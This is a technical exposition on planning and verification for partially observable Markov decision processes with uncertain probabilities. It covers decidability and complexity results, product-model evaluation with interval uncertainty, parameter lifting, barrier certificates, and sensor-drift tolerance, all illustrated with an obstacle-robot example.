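This is the robot's formula, with x in place of the sensor's reliability and n in place of the required lead. If some word has x = 0.51, then n = 100 gives a success probability of about 0.982, and a larger n can bring it as close to 1 as desired. If no word has x above 1/2, the good state is never more likely than the bad one, and the agent can't win with probability above 1/2. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart could also decide whether some word has x above 1/2, which is also undecidable.

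Therefore, no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a goal to within 0.2 for every POMDP. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) states the approximation problem in a lenient form, where any answer counts as correct if the value is within ε of the threshold. The problem is undecidable even in this form.

These results don't rule out solving a particular POMDP. The obstacle robot problem has a simple formula because we know the sensor is right more than half the time. In the proof, it is undecidable whether any word gives such an advantage.

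### Confirming that a controller exists

A program can still confirm that some policy reaches the goal with probability strictly above α whatever nature does. It lists finite-state controllers, computes better and better lower bounds on their robust values, and stops when a bound exceeds α. If no policy beats the threshold, the program runs forever, and the user can't tell this case from a slow search. Problems with this one-sided property are called "recursively enumerable".

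The search succeeds because reaching a goal takes finitely many steps. For a given policy and each N, take the set of choices by nature that keep the probability of success within N steps at or below α. If the uncertainty set is closed and bounded, as it is for intervals, this set of choices is compact and can only shrink as N grows. If it were nonempty for every N, some choice would belong to it for every N and keep the probability of ever succeeding at or below α, contrary to the assumption that the policy exceeds α against every choice. So there is a single N for which the policy exceeds α within N steps whatever nature chooses, and a controller that remembers N steps is enough.

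Safety is less straightforward, because the agent has to avoid the bad states forever. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves for ordinary POMDPs that if any policy stays safe with probability above α, some finite-state controller does too. Under any policy, the agent almost surely either enters a bad state or reaches a belief from which it can stay safe with probability 1. The controller can therefore imitate the original policy for long enough to reach one of these beliefs with probability above α, then switch to a finite-memory policy that keeps it safe.

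### Discounted rewards

An algorithm can also approximate the total discounted reward by cutting off runs after enough steps. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the rewards after step 149 change this total by less than 0.01.

The exact threshold question remains undecidable, and Latha, Žikelić and colleagues list it as such for strict thresholds. If the value equals the threshold, better approximations narrow the range around it but never rule out that the value is slightly higher. The question is also undecidable for the average reward in the worst runs, taken as a fixed share of all runs. It is open for expected reward minus a multiple of the variance, and for entropic risk, which weights outcomes exponentially.

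Without discounting, infinite runs cannot be cut off in this way. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues list the threshold problems for total reward and long-run average reward as undecidable under all four measures they study.

### Finite horizons and finite lists of models

If the run has a fixed number of steps, the agent can see only finitely many histories, and the problem becomes decidable. The number of policies is still enormous. With three actions, two possible readings and ten decisions, a deterministic policy specifies an action for each of 1,023 histories, so there are 3¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 489 digits.

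Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in the 1980s that the threshold problem for ordinary POMDPs with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, although it may need exponential time. "Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other in the class. The result assumes that the input size grows in proportion to the number of steps.

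*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, May 2026) proves that the problem stays PSPACE-complete when the designer has a finite list of candidate models and needs one policy for all of them. The extension is not obvious, because the best policy may have to be random. In the paper's example, one action gives a reward of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, and a second action does the reverse. Always taking the same one guarantees nothing, while choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. An even mixture of two other actions guarantees 0.75, although neither is the best choice in either model.

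Brice and colleagues show that, for n models, a random policy needs to mix at most n deterministic ones, though it could in principle mix an astronomical number. Each policy has n expected rewards, one for each model, so it corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space, and a random mixture corresponds to a weighted average of such points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in n dimensions equals a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. Brice and colleagues reduce this number to n, and then explore the policies without storing a full description of any of them.

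With a finite list of models, nature picks one for the whole run. If nature chooses again at every step from a rectangular polytope, the finite-horizon problem is decidable and PSPACE-hard, according to Latha, Žikelić and colleagues. Brice and colleagues say that the exact complexity of the version with an opponent who moves in every round is still open.

### Controllers of fixed size

Fixing the number of memory nodes also makes the problem decidable, because there are then only finitely many deterministic controllers. For the obstacle robot, a three-node controller has nine situations to handle, one for each combination of node and observation ("none yet", "left" or "right"). In each situation it chooses one of three actions and one of three next nodes, which gives 9⁹ possible controllers, or about 387 million. With five nodes there are 15¹⁵, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁷.

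Deciding whether some deterministic controller of a given size meets a threshold is NP-complete for an ordinary POMDP. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer. Here the proposed solution is the controller, which forms a Markov chain when combined with the model, and an algorithm can evaluate that chain in polynomial time. A polynomial-time check also exists for dynamic, rectangular uncertainty if nature sees the state, so the problem stays NP-complete there.

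Limiting memory has an even larger effect on the limit-sure problem, which is to decide whether the agent can reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This problem is undecidable for policies in general, but *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that it is NP-complete for policies with a constant amount of memory.

Randomised controllers are harder to optimise, because each random choice adds an unknown real number. Suppose the obstacle robot has a single node. After each reading it passes on the opposite side with probability x, passes on the same side with probability y, and otherwise looks again. Its success probability is

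(q·x + (1−q)·y) / (x + y)

which is a ratio of polynomials in the unknowns. Setting y to zero is best, and the result is then q for every positive x, so randomising doesn't help here. With more nodes, the polynomials have more variables and higher degrees.

Vlassis, Littman and Barber proved in 2012 that finding a good randomised controller of fixed size is NP-hard, or at least as hard as any problem in NP. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, showed that the task is equivalent to choosing the parameters of a parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are expressions in unknown parameters. This equivalence gives a sharper bound for thresholds of the form "at least", for which the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This is the class of problems that can be reduced to deciding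 whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

With static uncertainty, the question becomes whether some controller parameters work for all admissible probabilities. An algorithm can still decide this for a fixed number of nodes, because Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for the real numbers handles statements of the form "there exist … such that for all …". The procedure is far too slow for large models.

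*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finite sets of models that passes a statement of the same form to a logic solver, which calls a probabilistic model checker to evaluate sets of candidate policies. The method can also prove that no decision-tree policy of a given size works in every model. Enumeration alone could never prove such a negative result for controllers of unlimited size.

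If no controller of a given size works, a larger one still might. No algorithm can calculate in advance how much memory is enough to beat a strict threshold. If one could, checking all controllers up to that size would solve the undecidable problem.

### Requirements on infinite runs

The ω-regular objectives are a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes everything expressible in linear temporal logic. Safety and reachability objectives belong to this class, as do Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, which concern recurring events. A Büchi objective requires the agent to visit a goal state infinitely often, as when a robot must keep returning to its charging station. A co-Büchi objective requires the agent to visit a bad state only finitely often.

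The difficulty also depends on how reliably the agent has to meet the objective. Sure satisfaction means that every possible run meets the objective, whatever nature does. Almost-sure satisfaction means that the agent meets it with probability 1, and limit-sure satisfaction means that the agent can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired. The quantitative question is whether the optimal robust value is at least a given number p.

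With a required lead of 2, the obstacle robot's readings could alternate between "left" and "right" forever. This has probability 0, so the robot chooses a side almost surely but not surely.

In August 2026, Latha, Reji and colleagues proved that uncertain POMDPs with dynamic uncertainty, whose uncertainty sets are rectangular polytopes, are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games for all ω-regular objectives. Turning a game into an uncertain POMDP is the harder direction because the timing differs. In the game, nature may receive an observation between the agent's move and its own, but in an uncertain POMDP it responds to the agent's action immediately. The construction therefore inserts a waiting state before each of nature's moves, where the agent has only one action and nature receives the missing observation. Nature's options in the game become the corners of the uncertainty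 set.

Both translations take polynomial time, so the complexity results for games that Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger surveyed in 2013 also apply to uncertain POMDPs. The table lists the results for agents that can't see the state.

| Objective | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
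| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state; open if not | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state; open if not | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Co-Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

An EXPTIME-complete problem has an algorithm that takes exponential time in the worst case, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist. The two open cases are long-standing problems about games in which both players have a limited view.

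Every entry in the table becomes decidable if both the agent and nature see the state. The sure, almost-sure and limit-sure questions then take linear time for safety and reachability and quadratic time for Büchi and co-Büchi. The undecidability therefore comes from the hidden state, not from unknown probabilities alone. The best expected discounted reward in an ordinary MDP can be found in polynomial time, but Latha, Žikelić and colleagues show that with unknown probabilities, even when states are visible, finding it is as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

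### Why probability 1 can be easier than probability 0.9

For reachability and Büchi objectives in an ordinary POMDP, almost-sure satisfaction depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. A belief's support is the set of states to which it assigns positive probability. There are infinitely many beliefs, but a POMDP with |S| states has at most 2^|S| − 1 supports, so an algorithm can examine all of them.

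For the obstacle robot, the support starts as {left, right}, and no number of readings changes it, because each reading is possible in both states. Passing on either side fails in one of these states, so the robot cannot succeed with probability 1 for any q strictly between 0 and 1.

If the uncertainty set is graph-preserving, no transition's probability can drop to zero. All admissible models then have the same supports, so one calculation answers the almost-sure question for the whole set.

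*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) uses supports to plan for temporal-logic objectives in ordinary POMDPs. Its planner rewards the agent for reaching beliefs that give high probability to states from which success is certain. This probability is a lower bound on the true chance of success. The planner can't reward the true chance itself, because even the question of whether the agent can meet a Büchi objective with positive probability is undecidable.

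Supports are not enough for co-Büchi and more complex objectives. Suppose the robot faces an endless series of obstacles, each on a random side, and survives its collisions. It must get past infinitely many obstacles safely and collide only finitely often. It can do this by requiring a lead of 1 at the first obstacle, 2 at the second, and so on. With q = 0.7, the probability of a collision at obstacle k is less than (3/7)^k. These bounds sum to 0.75, so the expected number of collisions over the infinite run is below 0.75, and the number of collisions is finite with probability 1.

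No finite-state controller can achieve this. Finite memory limits how sure the robot can be before it passes an obstacle, so the probability of a collision at each obstacle never falls below some fixed positive level, and over infinitely many obstacles the robot collides infinitely often. An analysis of supports also gives the wrong answer, because it records only that a collision is possible at every obstacle.

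### POMDPs that reveal their state

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which the analysis of supports is correct. It uses parity objectives, which can express every ω-regular objective. Each state has a numerical priority, and a run succeeds if the highest priority it visits infinitely often is even. In the example with endless obstacles, looking would have priority 1, a safe passage 2 and a collision 3.

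A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every strategy, the agent's history identifies the current state infinitely often with probability 1. One example is a system that keeps resetting at random and signals each reset. For weakly revealing POMDPs, deciding almost-sure satisfaction is EXPTIME-complete if all priorities are 0, 1 or 2, which covers Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. With priorities 1, 2 and 3, it is undecidable. The undecidability proof places an arbitrary probabilistic automaton between consecutive revelations, so that the agent succeeds only if some words have acceptance probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

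A strongly revealing POMDP meets the stricter condition that every transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. Deciding almost-sure satisfaction is then EXPTIME-complete for all parity objectives. Checking whether a POMDP is strongly revealing takes polynomial time, while checking whether it is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete.

Belly and colleagues illustrate strong revelation with a variant of the tiger problem, a standard example in which an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. In their variant, listening has a small chance of revealing the tiger's position with certainty. Similarly, if each look had a 1 per cent chance of giving the obstacle robot an unmistakable view of the obstacle, the robot could wait for such a view and get through with probability 1.

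Adding revelations also gives a partial test for any POMDP. The extra signals can only help the agent, so if no strategy succeeds almost surely with them, none does without them. The test works in only one direction. The obstacle robot, for example, can succeed almost surely with the extra signals but not without them.

Revelations help less against an opponent, since Belly and colleagues prove that almost-sure co-Büchi satisfaction is undecidable even in strongly revealing two-player games. Graph-preserving uncertainty avoids this problem because nature can't reduce any transition's probability to zero. A strategy based on supports needs only finite memory, and under such a strategy every transition's probability stays at or above a fixed positive bound. The graph alone then determines which states recur forever, so the result for strongly revealing POMDPs extends to graph-preserving uncertain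 ones, under both static and dynamic uncertainty.

A different restriction makes it possible to approximate probabilities below 1. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study POMDPs in which an agent that knows the current state will also know every later state. For these POMDPs, an algorithm can approximate, to any precision, the best probability of reaching a goal. The obstacle robot belongs to this class when q has an exact value. The obstacle does not move, so a robot that knew the obstacle's side could not lose track of it, even though its sensor never reveals that side with certainty.

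## How is a given controller checked against every admissible model?

Once a designer fixes a finite-state controller, the agent has no decisions left, and only the model's probabilities are unknown. The standard method then computes the controller's robust value with a variant of dynamic programming. Simulation cannot check every admissible model, because each simulation tests only one and an uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many. Even for one model, each additional correct digit requires a hundred times as many runs.

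### The product model

The calculation begins by combining the uncertain POMDP and the controller into a product model. Each of its states is a pair (s, n) of a POMDP state s and a memory node n. In this pair, the controller receives the observation O(s), picks action a with probability δ(a | n, O(s)) and moves to node η(n, O(s)). The transition probabilities are

P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = Σ_a δ(a | n, O(s)) · P(s, a, s′) if n′ = η(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise

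Each P(s, a, s′) can still take any value in its interval, so the result is a Markov chain with uncertain probabilities, which Galesloot and colleagues call a robust Markov chain. It has at most |S| · |N| states. Their aircraft collision benchmark has 13,552 states, so with a nine-node controller the chain has up to 121,968.

The obstacle robot's product is much smaller. The required lead is 2 and left and right are symmetric, so only three situations matter while the robot is looking: a correct lead of one, a tie, and a wrong lead of one.

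### The robust Bellman equation and the greedy rule

Let V(s, n) be the worst expected reward from the pair (s, n) onwards. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation

V(s, n) = R(s, n) + min_P Σ_(s′,n′) P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) · V(s′, n′)

Here R(s, n) is the average reward for the controller's action in that pair, and the minimum ranges over the admissible distributions. For costs, this minimum becomes a maximum. There is no maximum over actions because the controller already determines how they are chosen. When V is the probability of reaching a goal, all rewards are zero, and V is 1 at the goal and 0 at failure. The controller's robust value is the average of V(s, n₀) over the initial belief, where n₀ is the starting node.

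An algorithm can solve the equation by starting with V = 0 everywhere except at the goal and repeatedly replacing V with the right-hand side. Suilen notes that under rectangularity an equation of this kind has a unique least solution, which is the worst-case value. If rewards are never negative, the estimates rise towards this value, so stopping early gives a safe lower bound. For costs, stopping early understates the worst case, so the user needs a separate bound on the remaining error.

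Each update contains a small optimisation problem, in which nature chooses the distribution with the lowest expected value. With interval uncertainty, a greedy rule solves it:

1. Give every successor its lower bound.
2. Sort the successors from the lowest value to the highest.
3. Raise the first successor's probability to its upper bound, then the next one's, until the probabilities add up to one.

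Suppose three successors are worth 10, 4 and 0, with intervals [0.2, 0.6], [0.1, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.5]. The lower bounds add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to distribute. The successor worth 0 takes 0.3 of this and reaches its upper bound of 0.5. The successor worth 4 takes the other 0.2 and ends at 0.3, and the successor worth 10 stays at 0.2. The worst expected value is

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.2

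Sorting in the opposite order gives the best case, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and an expected value of 6.8.

If one successor is below its upper bound while a more valuable one is above its lower bound, moving probability from the more valuable one to the other lowers the expected value. The greedy distribution leaves no such pair, so it minimizes the expected value. The ranking of successors can change as the estimates of V change, so the algorithm sorts them again at every update. The inner problem also has a dual form, which is useful when the controller is unknown.

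### Evaluating the obstacle controller

Write x₊, x₀ and x₋ for the probability of success from a correct lead of one, a tie and a wrong lead of one. With a required lead of 2, they satisfy

x₊ = q + (1−q) · x₀

x₀ = q · x₊ + (1−q) · x₋

x₋ = q · x₀

A correct reading leads to a better outcome than a wrong one in all three situations, so the greedy rule gives the correct reading the lowest admissible probability, 0.7. Solving the equations with q = 0.7 gives the last column of the table.

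| Situation | Value after a correct reading | Value after a wrong reading | Worst-case success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct lead of one | 1 | 0.845 | 0.953 |
| Tie | 0.953 | 0.591 | 0.845 |
| Wrong lead of one | 0.845 | 0 | 0.591 |

The robot starts from a tie, so its robust value is 0.845, which matches the formula for general k. Repeated updates converge to the same value without the need to solve the equations. The estimate for a tie is 0.490 after two updates, 0.696 after four, 0.782 after six and 0.819 after eight. Every two updates multiply the remaining error by 0.42.

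Galesloot and colleagues run this calculation in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, each time their planning algorithm produces a new controller. Evaluation takes most of the algorithm's total running time, which was almost three hours on average for up to 50 rounds in the aircraft benchmark. More memory nodes make the product larger, and worse controllers typically take longer to evaluate, probably because they take longer to reach the goal.

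### Memory copies make the bound pessimistic

The product model treats (s, n₁) and (s, n₂) as different states, so nature can choose different probabilities for the same POMDP state and action depending on the controller's memory node. A real sensor with a constant error rate would have the same probabilities at every memory node.

The rover that measures the size and then the texture of sand shows how much this can matter. Suppose again that the sand is large and angular. The size measurement is wrong with probability e₁ and the texture measurement with probability e₂, and both probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.3. A second error cancels the first, so the rover picks the right route if both measurements are correct or both are wrong. With constant error rates, the probability of picking the right route is

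(1−e₁)(1−e₂) + e₁e₂

The lowest value is 0.58, when both error rates are 0.3. In the product model, e₂ can also take a different value after each result of the size measurement. The worst case is 0.3 after a correct "large" and 0.1 after a wrong "small", which gives a bound of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that the product never understates the worst-case cost, because the memory copies only add to nature's options. They accept a possible overestimate to keep the computation manageable. Each update handles one product state at a time, and it is unclear how to make nature choose the same probabilities at all memory nodes.

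The bound of 0.52 is pessimistic if the error rates are constant, but exact under dynamic uncertainty, because nature can then adapt the rates to what has happened, as it did after the first flip in the coin example. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues prove more generally that, for observation errors, a nature that responds to the whole history can do no more damage than one that responds only to the state, action and current memory node. The rest of the history gives nature no advantage because the controller's future behaviour depends on the past only through its memory node.

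A carelessly built product can be too pessimistic even under dynamic uncertainty. Suppose a robot moves to one of two rooms with probability exactly 1/2 each, and its sensor then reports the room correctly with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If the product combines the move and the reading into one step, each correct outcome has probability between 0.35 and 0.45, and each wrong one between 0.05 and 0.15. Nature could then choose 0.45 (correct) and 0.15 (wrong) for the first room, and 0.35 and 0.05 for the second. These four numbers add to one, but they put the robot in the first room with probability 0.6 instead of 1/2.

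Kraske and colleagues avoid this with a two-step interval Markov chain. The first step moves the POMDP state, and the second draws the observation and updates the memory, so the probabilities for each step must sum to one separately. Each POMDP step now takes two steps in the chain, so the horizon doubles and the discount factor per step becomes √γ.

### Constant parameters and parameter lifting

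To obtain 0.58 for the rover, an algorithm must use the same value of e₂ at both memory nodes. A parametric Markov chain enforces this by keeping the unknown probabilities as symbols. The success probability is then a function of these parameters, such as q²/(q² + (1−q)²) for the obstacle robot with k = 2, and the algorithm must minimize it over the admissible range.

For larger models, the function can be enormous. Checking a threshold for every parameter value in a range is NP-hard (Kraske et al.).

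Parameter lifting, which Quatmann and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids computing the function:

1. Give each product state its own copy of every parameter that occurs there, and let the copies vary independently.
2. Replace each range of parameter values by a choice among its endpoints, or among its corners if several parameters occur at one state. This turns the chain into an ordinary MDP in which nature picks the corners.
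3. Solve the MDP for nature's worst case. If the result meets the threshold, every parameter value in the range does too.
4. Otherwise, solve for the best case. If even that misses the threshold, every parameter value in the range fails. If neither test is conclusive, split the range and repeat the procedure on each part.

Using only corners is valid if each transition probability is linear in each parameter separately, because a linear expression is smallest at an end of its range.

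Suppose the rover has to pick the right route with probability at least 0.56. On the full range, parameter lifting gives the same inconclusive bound as the product, 0.52, because it also lets e₂ differ between memory nodes. Splitting the range of e₂ reduces this freedom:

| Range of e₂ | Worst-case bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.520 | Split |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.590 | Accept |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.550 | Split |
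| 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.585 | Accept |
| 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.565 | Accept |

Three accepted ranges cover all values of e₂, so the rover meets the requirement. The algorithm does not need to split the range of e₁, which occurs at only one memory node. With a threshold of exactly 0.58, the algorithm would keep splitting forever, because the bound for the range next to 0.3 approaches 0.58 without reaching it. In practice, tools stop splitting at a chosen tolerance.

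Splitting takes a lot of computation when many parameters each occur at several product states, because halving the ranges of m parameters creates 2^m parts. The obstacle robot needs no splitting, because nature picks the same value, q = 0.7, at every memory node.

A finite list of candidate models has no range to split, so it requires a different kind of search. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* uses formal verification to find the model on which a given controller performs worst, in sets of more than a hundred thousand models.

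### Barrier certificates

Some safety requirements concern the agent's belief at a given time rather than the average outcome of its runs. For example, a designer may call a belief unsafe if it gives the bad states a total probability above λ, and require that the agent never hold an unsafe belief after τ steps.

A barrier certificate is a function B of time and belief that separates the reachable beliefs from the unsafe ones. It has to satisfy three conditions:

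- B(0, b₀) < 0 for the initial belief b₀.
- B(t+1, b′) ≤ B(t, b) whenever b′ can follow b.
- B(τ, b) > 0 for every unsafe belief b.

Since B starts below zero and never increases, it cannot be positive at time τ, so no run can end in an unsafe belief. The proof does not need to list the possible histories.

In the obstacle example, a certificate can show that two looks never raise the belief in "left" above 0.99. The odds b/(1−b) start at 1, and a reading multiplies them by at most 0.9/0.1 = 9. A suitable function is

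B(t, b) = 9^(−t) · b/(1−b) − 1.01

B starts at −0.01 and cannot increase. A belief above 0.99 has odds above 99, so after two looks it would make B greater than 99/81 − 1.01, which is positive. Such a belief is therefore unreachable, even if nature changes q between looks.

Certificates are rarely this easy to find by hand. In *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018), Ahmadi and colleagues automate the search for certificates when a POMDP's probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. They treat the belief as the state of a switched system, in which each action selects a different update rule. They look for a polynomial B and express its conditions by requiring certain polynomials never to be negative. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, and semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, can search for such sums. They demonstrate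 the method on a Mars rover.

*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019), a related paper on ordinary POMDPs, finds a function for each action and combines these functions through their convex hull. This avoids a joint search that would require too much computation.

The number of states remains a serious obstacle. A belief over 11 states has 10 independent coordinates, and a general polynomial of degree four in 10 variables has 1,001 coefficients. With 101 states, the polynomial has about 4.6 million. Failing to find a certificate also does not show that the agent is unsafe. The requirement is stricter than a bound on average risk, because one possible sequence of observations, however unlikely, is enough to violate it.

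### Evaluating the evaluation

Krale and colleagues treat policy evaluation as a problem in its own right. Computing a policy's robust value requires a worst-case nature policy, which is hard to compute. They find one by fixing the agent's policy and solving an equivalent MDP in which nature is the only decision-maker.

Krale and colleagues also examine whether common benchmarks test robustness. A method that ignores most of nature's options can still do well on a problem like the obstacle robot's, where planning for q = 0.7 alone is enough. They therefore construct three benchmarks that require a richer set of nature policies, and their experiments confirm that assuming a naive nature is not enough to solve them.

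A controller's robust value alone does not show whether a better controller exists. Krale and colleagues therefore extend two upper bounds from ordinary POMDPs to uncertain ones. The robust value is a lower bound on what the best controller can guarantee, so the possible improvement is at most the gap between that value and an upper bound. In their experiments, the evaluation method was accurate and the upper bounds were solid baselines.

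Assuming that the agent can see the state gives a simple upper bound. For the obstacle robot, this bound is a success probability of 1, so the controller with k = 2 is within 0.155 of the best possible guarantee. When the goal is to minimize cost, the same assumption gives a lower bound, which Galesloot and colleagues compute for their benchmarks. In the aircraft benchmark, the bound is 94.24 and the median for their controllers is 103.30. In a benchmark where the agent has to intercept another robot before it leaves through one of two exits, the bound is 16.99 and the median is 56.20. A large gap is often hard to interpret, because it may mean that the controllers are poor or that the agent needs the state information that the bound assumes it has.

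### How far may a sensor drift?

Designers often have only an estimate of a sensor's accuracy and no reliable interval around it. Kraske and colleagues therefore reverse the question. For a given controller and an acceptable loss Δ, they compute the largest deviation δ such that

V(Z₀) − V(Z) ≤ Δ for every Z with |Z(o | a, s) − Z₀(o | a, s)| ≤ δ

Here Z₀ is the nominal observation model, Z is the true one and V is the controller's value. Observations that are impossible under Z₀ must also be impossible under Z, so the result does not cover a fault that produces a new reading.

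The Robust Interval Search algorithm uses bisection to find the largest δ at which the controller passes. This works because a larger δ only adds models to the set, so it can never improve the worst case. The algorithm tests the middle of the remaining interval for δ, then keeps the upper half if the controller passes and the lower half if it fails. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, this takes about 24 tests, however many observation probabilities the model has. Each test evaluates the two-step interval chain for dynamic uncertainty or uses parameter lifting for static uncertainty.

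Suppose the obstacle robot's nominal reliability is 0.8 and it must succeed with probability at least 0.9. With k = 2, the requirement is

(q/(1−q))² ≥ 9

The robot therefore needs q ≥ 0.75, and the largest tolerable deviation is 0.05. With two more memory nodes (k = 3), it needs only q ≥ 0.675, which more than doubles the tolerable deviation to almost 0.125.

Kraske and colleagues found that tolerances differed widely across standard benchmarks. They tested the tiger problem, which has two doors; the baby problem, in which an agent decides when to feed a baby based on its crying; and RockSample, in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to sample. The table gives the largest deviation for each of three acceptable losses under dynamic uncertainty.

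| Problem | 5% loss | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| Baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |
| RockSample, 5×5 grid | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | 1.0000 |

The tiger controller can lose 5 per cent of its value if the listening accuracy changes by a third of a percentage point. The RockSample controller never loses more than about 35 per cent, however wrong the observation model is.

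To check whether the dynamic bound was pessimistic, Kraske and colleagues sampled at least 100,000 extreme observation models per setting, each with constant error rates. The worst losses among these models matched the bound, so it was not pessimistic on these problems, even for static uncertainty. On a simplified version of the rover problem, static and dynamic uncertainty gave different results. With a deviation of 0.1, the worst-case value was 0.8521 under static uncertainty and 0.8466 under dynamic uncertainty. For an acceptable loss of 10 per cent, the tolerable deviation was 0.1078 under static uncertainty and 0.1006 under dynamic uncertainty.

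The difference in running time was much larger:

| Problem | Relevant parameters | Dynamic | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5×5 grid | 2 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| RockSample, 7×7 grid | 2 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| Tiger, 4-step policy | 6 | 0.005 s | 14 s |
| Tiger, 5-step policy | 8 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, 6-step policy | 10 | 0.013 s | Out of memory |

The RockSample times are only roughly comparable, because the static tests covered 35 steps and the dynamic ones an infinite horizon. The number of relevant parameters limited the static method more than the number of states did. The larger RockSample problem has 43,008 parameters, but the model checker Storm could eliminate all but two by simplification. The dynamic method handled a chain of more than 1.5 million states in about 31 minutes.

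The same analysis can show how much a policy depends on its observations. In a cancer-screening example, the nominal test misses 20 per cent of early cancers and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of healthy patients. The policy achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years with this test. Once the acceptable loss reaches about 48 quality-adjusted life years, the tolerable deviation is 1, so no deterioration of the test can reduce the policy's value by more than that.

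It can also help a designer choose between policies that look equally good under their nominal models. Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a machine that is 99 per cent accurate and the other for one that is about 90 per cent accurate. Each policy accepted roughly one in a hundred defective parts when its machine worked as expected. The policy for the less accurate machine tolerated much more measurement error before it exceeded a given limit on accepted defects.

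## Can robust plans be computed over beliefs?

The standard way to solve an ordinary POMDP is dynamic programming over beliefs. This is difficult when the probabilities are uncertain, because the agent then cannot work out its belief. Several methods avoid this difficulty by making assumptions about nature or by restricting the uncertainty to a short list of models. So far they solve only small problems.

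### Plans as linear functions of the belief

Suppose the obstacle robot's sensor has q = 0.8 exactly, and a run is worth 1 if the robot gets through and 0 if it collides. Let b be the robot's belief that the obstacle is on the left. Passing on the right is worth b, and passing on the left is worth 1 − b. Looking once and passing on the side opposite the reading is worth 0.8 at every belief.

Each plan's value is a linear function of the belief, so an algorithm can store it as a vector with one entry per state. Here the vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). If the robot has time for only one look, it should pass on the right at once if b is above 0.8, pass on the left at once if b is below 0.2, and look otherwise.

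The same idea works for any POMDP. Researchers call the vectors α-vectors, and the best value at belief b is

V(b) = max_(α ∈ Γ) Σ_s b(s) · α(s)

where Γ is the set of stored vectors. This function is convex and consists of flat pieces. To plan one step further ahead, the algorithm picks an action a and, for each observation z, an existing vector α_z to follow next. Every such combination gives a new vector:

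α(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ_(s′,z) P(s, a, s′) · O(s′, z) · α_z(s′)

The number of possible plans grows very fast with the number of steps. If the obstacle robot has n plans for the remaining steps, adding one step gives it n² + 2 plans, because it can first pass on either side, or look and then follow any of the n plans after each of the two possible readings. Starting from two plans, four extra steps give 6, 38, 1,446 and 2,090,918 plans.

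Algorithms therefore discard vectors that are never the best. Point-based algorithms keep only the vectors that are best at some belief in a finite set. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced in 2004, chooses these beliefs as it runs. It maintains a lower and an upper bound on V and repeatedly searches forward from the initial belief towards beliefs where the two bounds are far apart.

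### What goes wrong when the probabilities are uncertain

Updating a belief with Bayes' rule requires the probabilities that nature chose. If q can change between looks within [0.7, 0.9], a reading of "left" followed by one of "right" can leave the belief in "left" anywhere between 0.206 and 0.794. If q were constant, the two readings would cancel and the belief would be exactly 0.5.

The agent could keep track of every belief consistent with its observations, but Rasouli and Saghafian show that even this set does not contain enough information to choose the best action. In their example, a physician treats a patient without knowing whether the patient is healthy or sick. The treatment lowers utility by 50 if the patient was healthy and by 20 if the patient was sick. The physician must then decide whether to treat again. The table gives the worst expected utility of each choice.

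| | Patient was healthy | Patient was sick | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future only, treat again | −4.5 | −10.25 | −10.25 |
| Future only, do not treat | −5 | −10 | −10 |
| Past and future, treat again | −54.5 | −30.25 | −54.5 |
| Past and future, do not treat | −55 | −30 | −55 |

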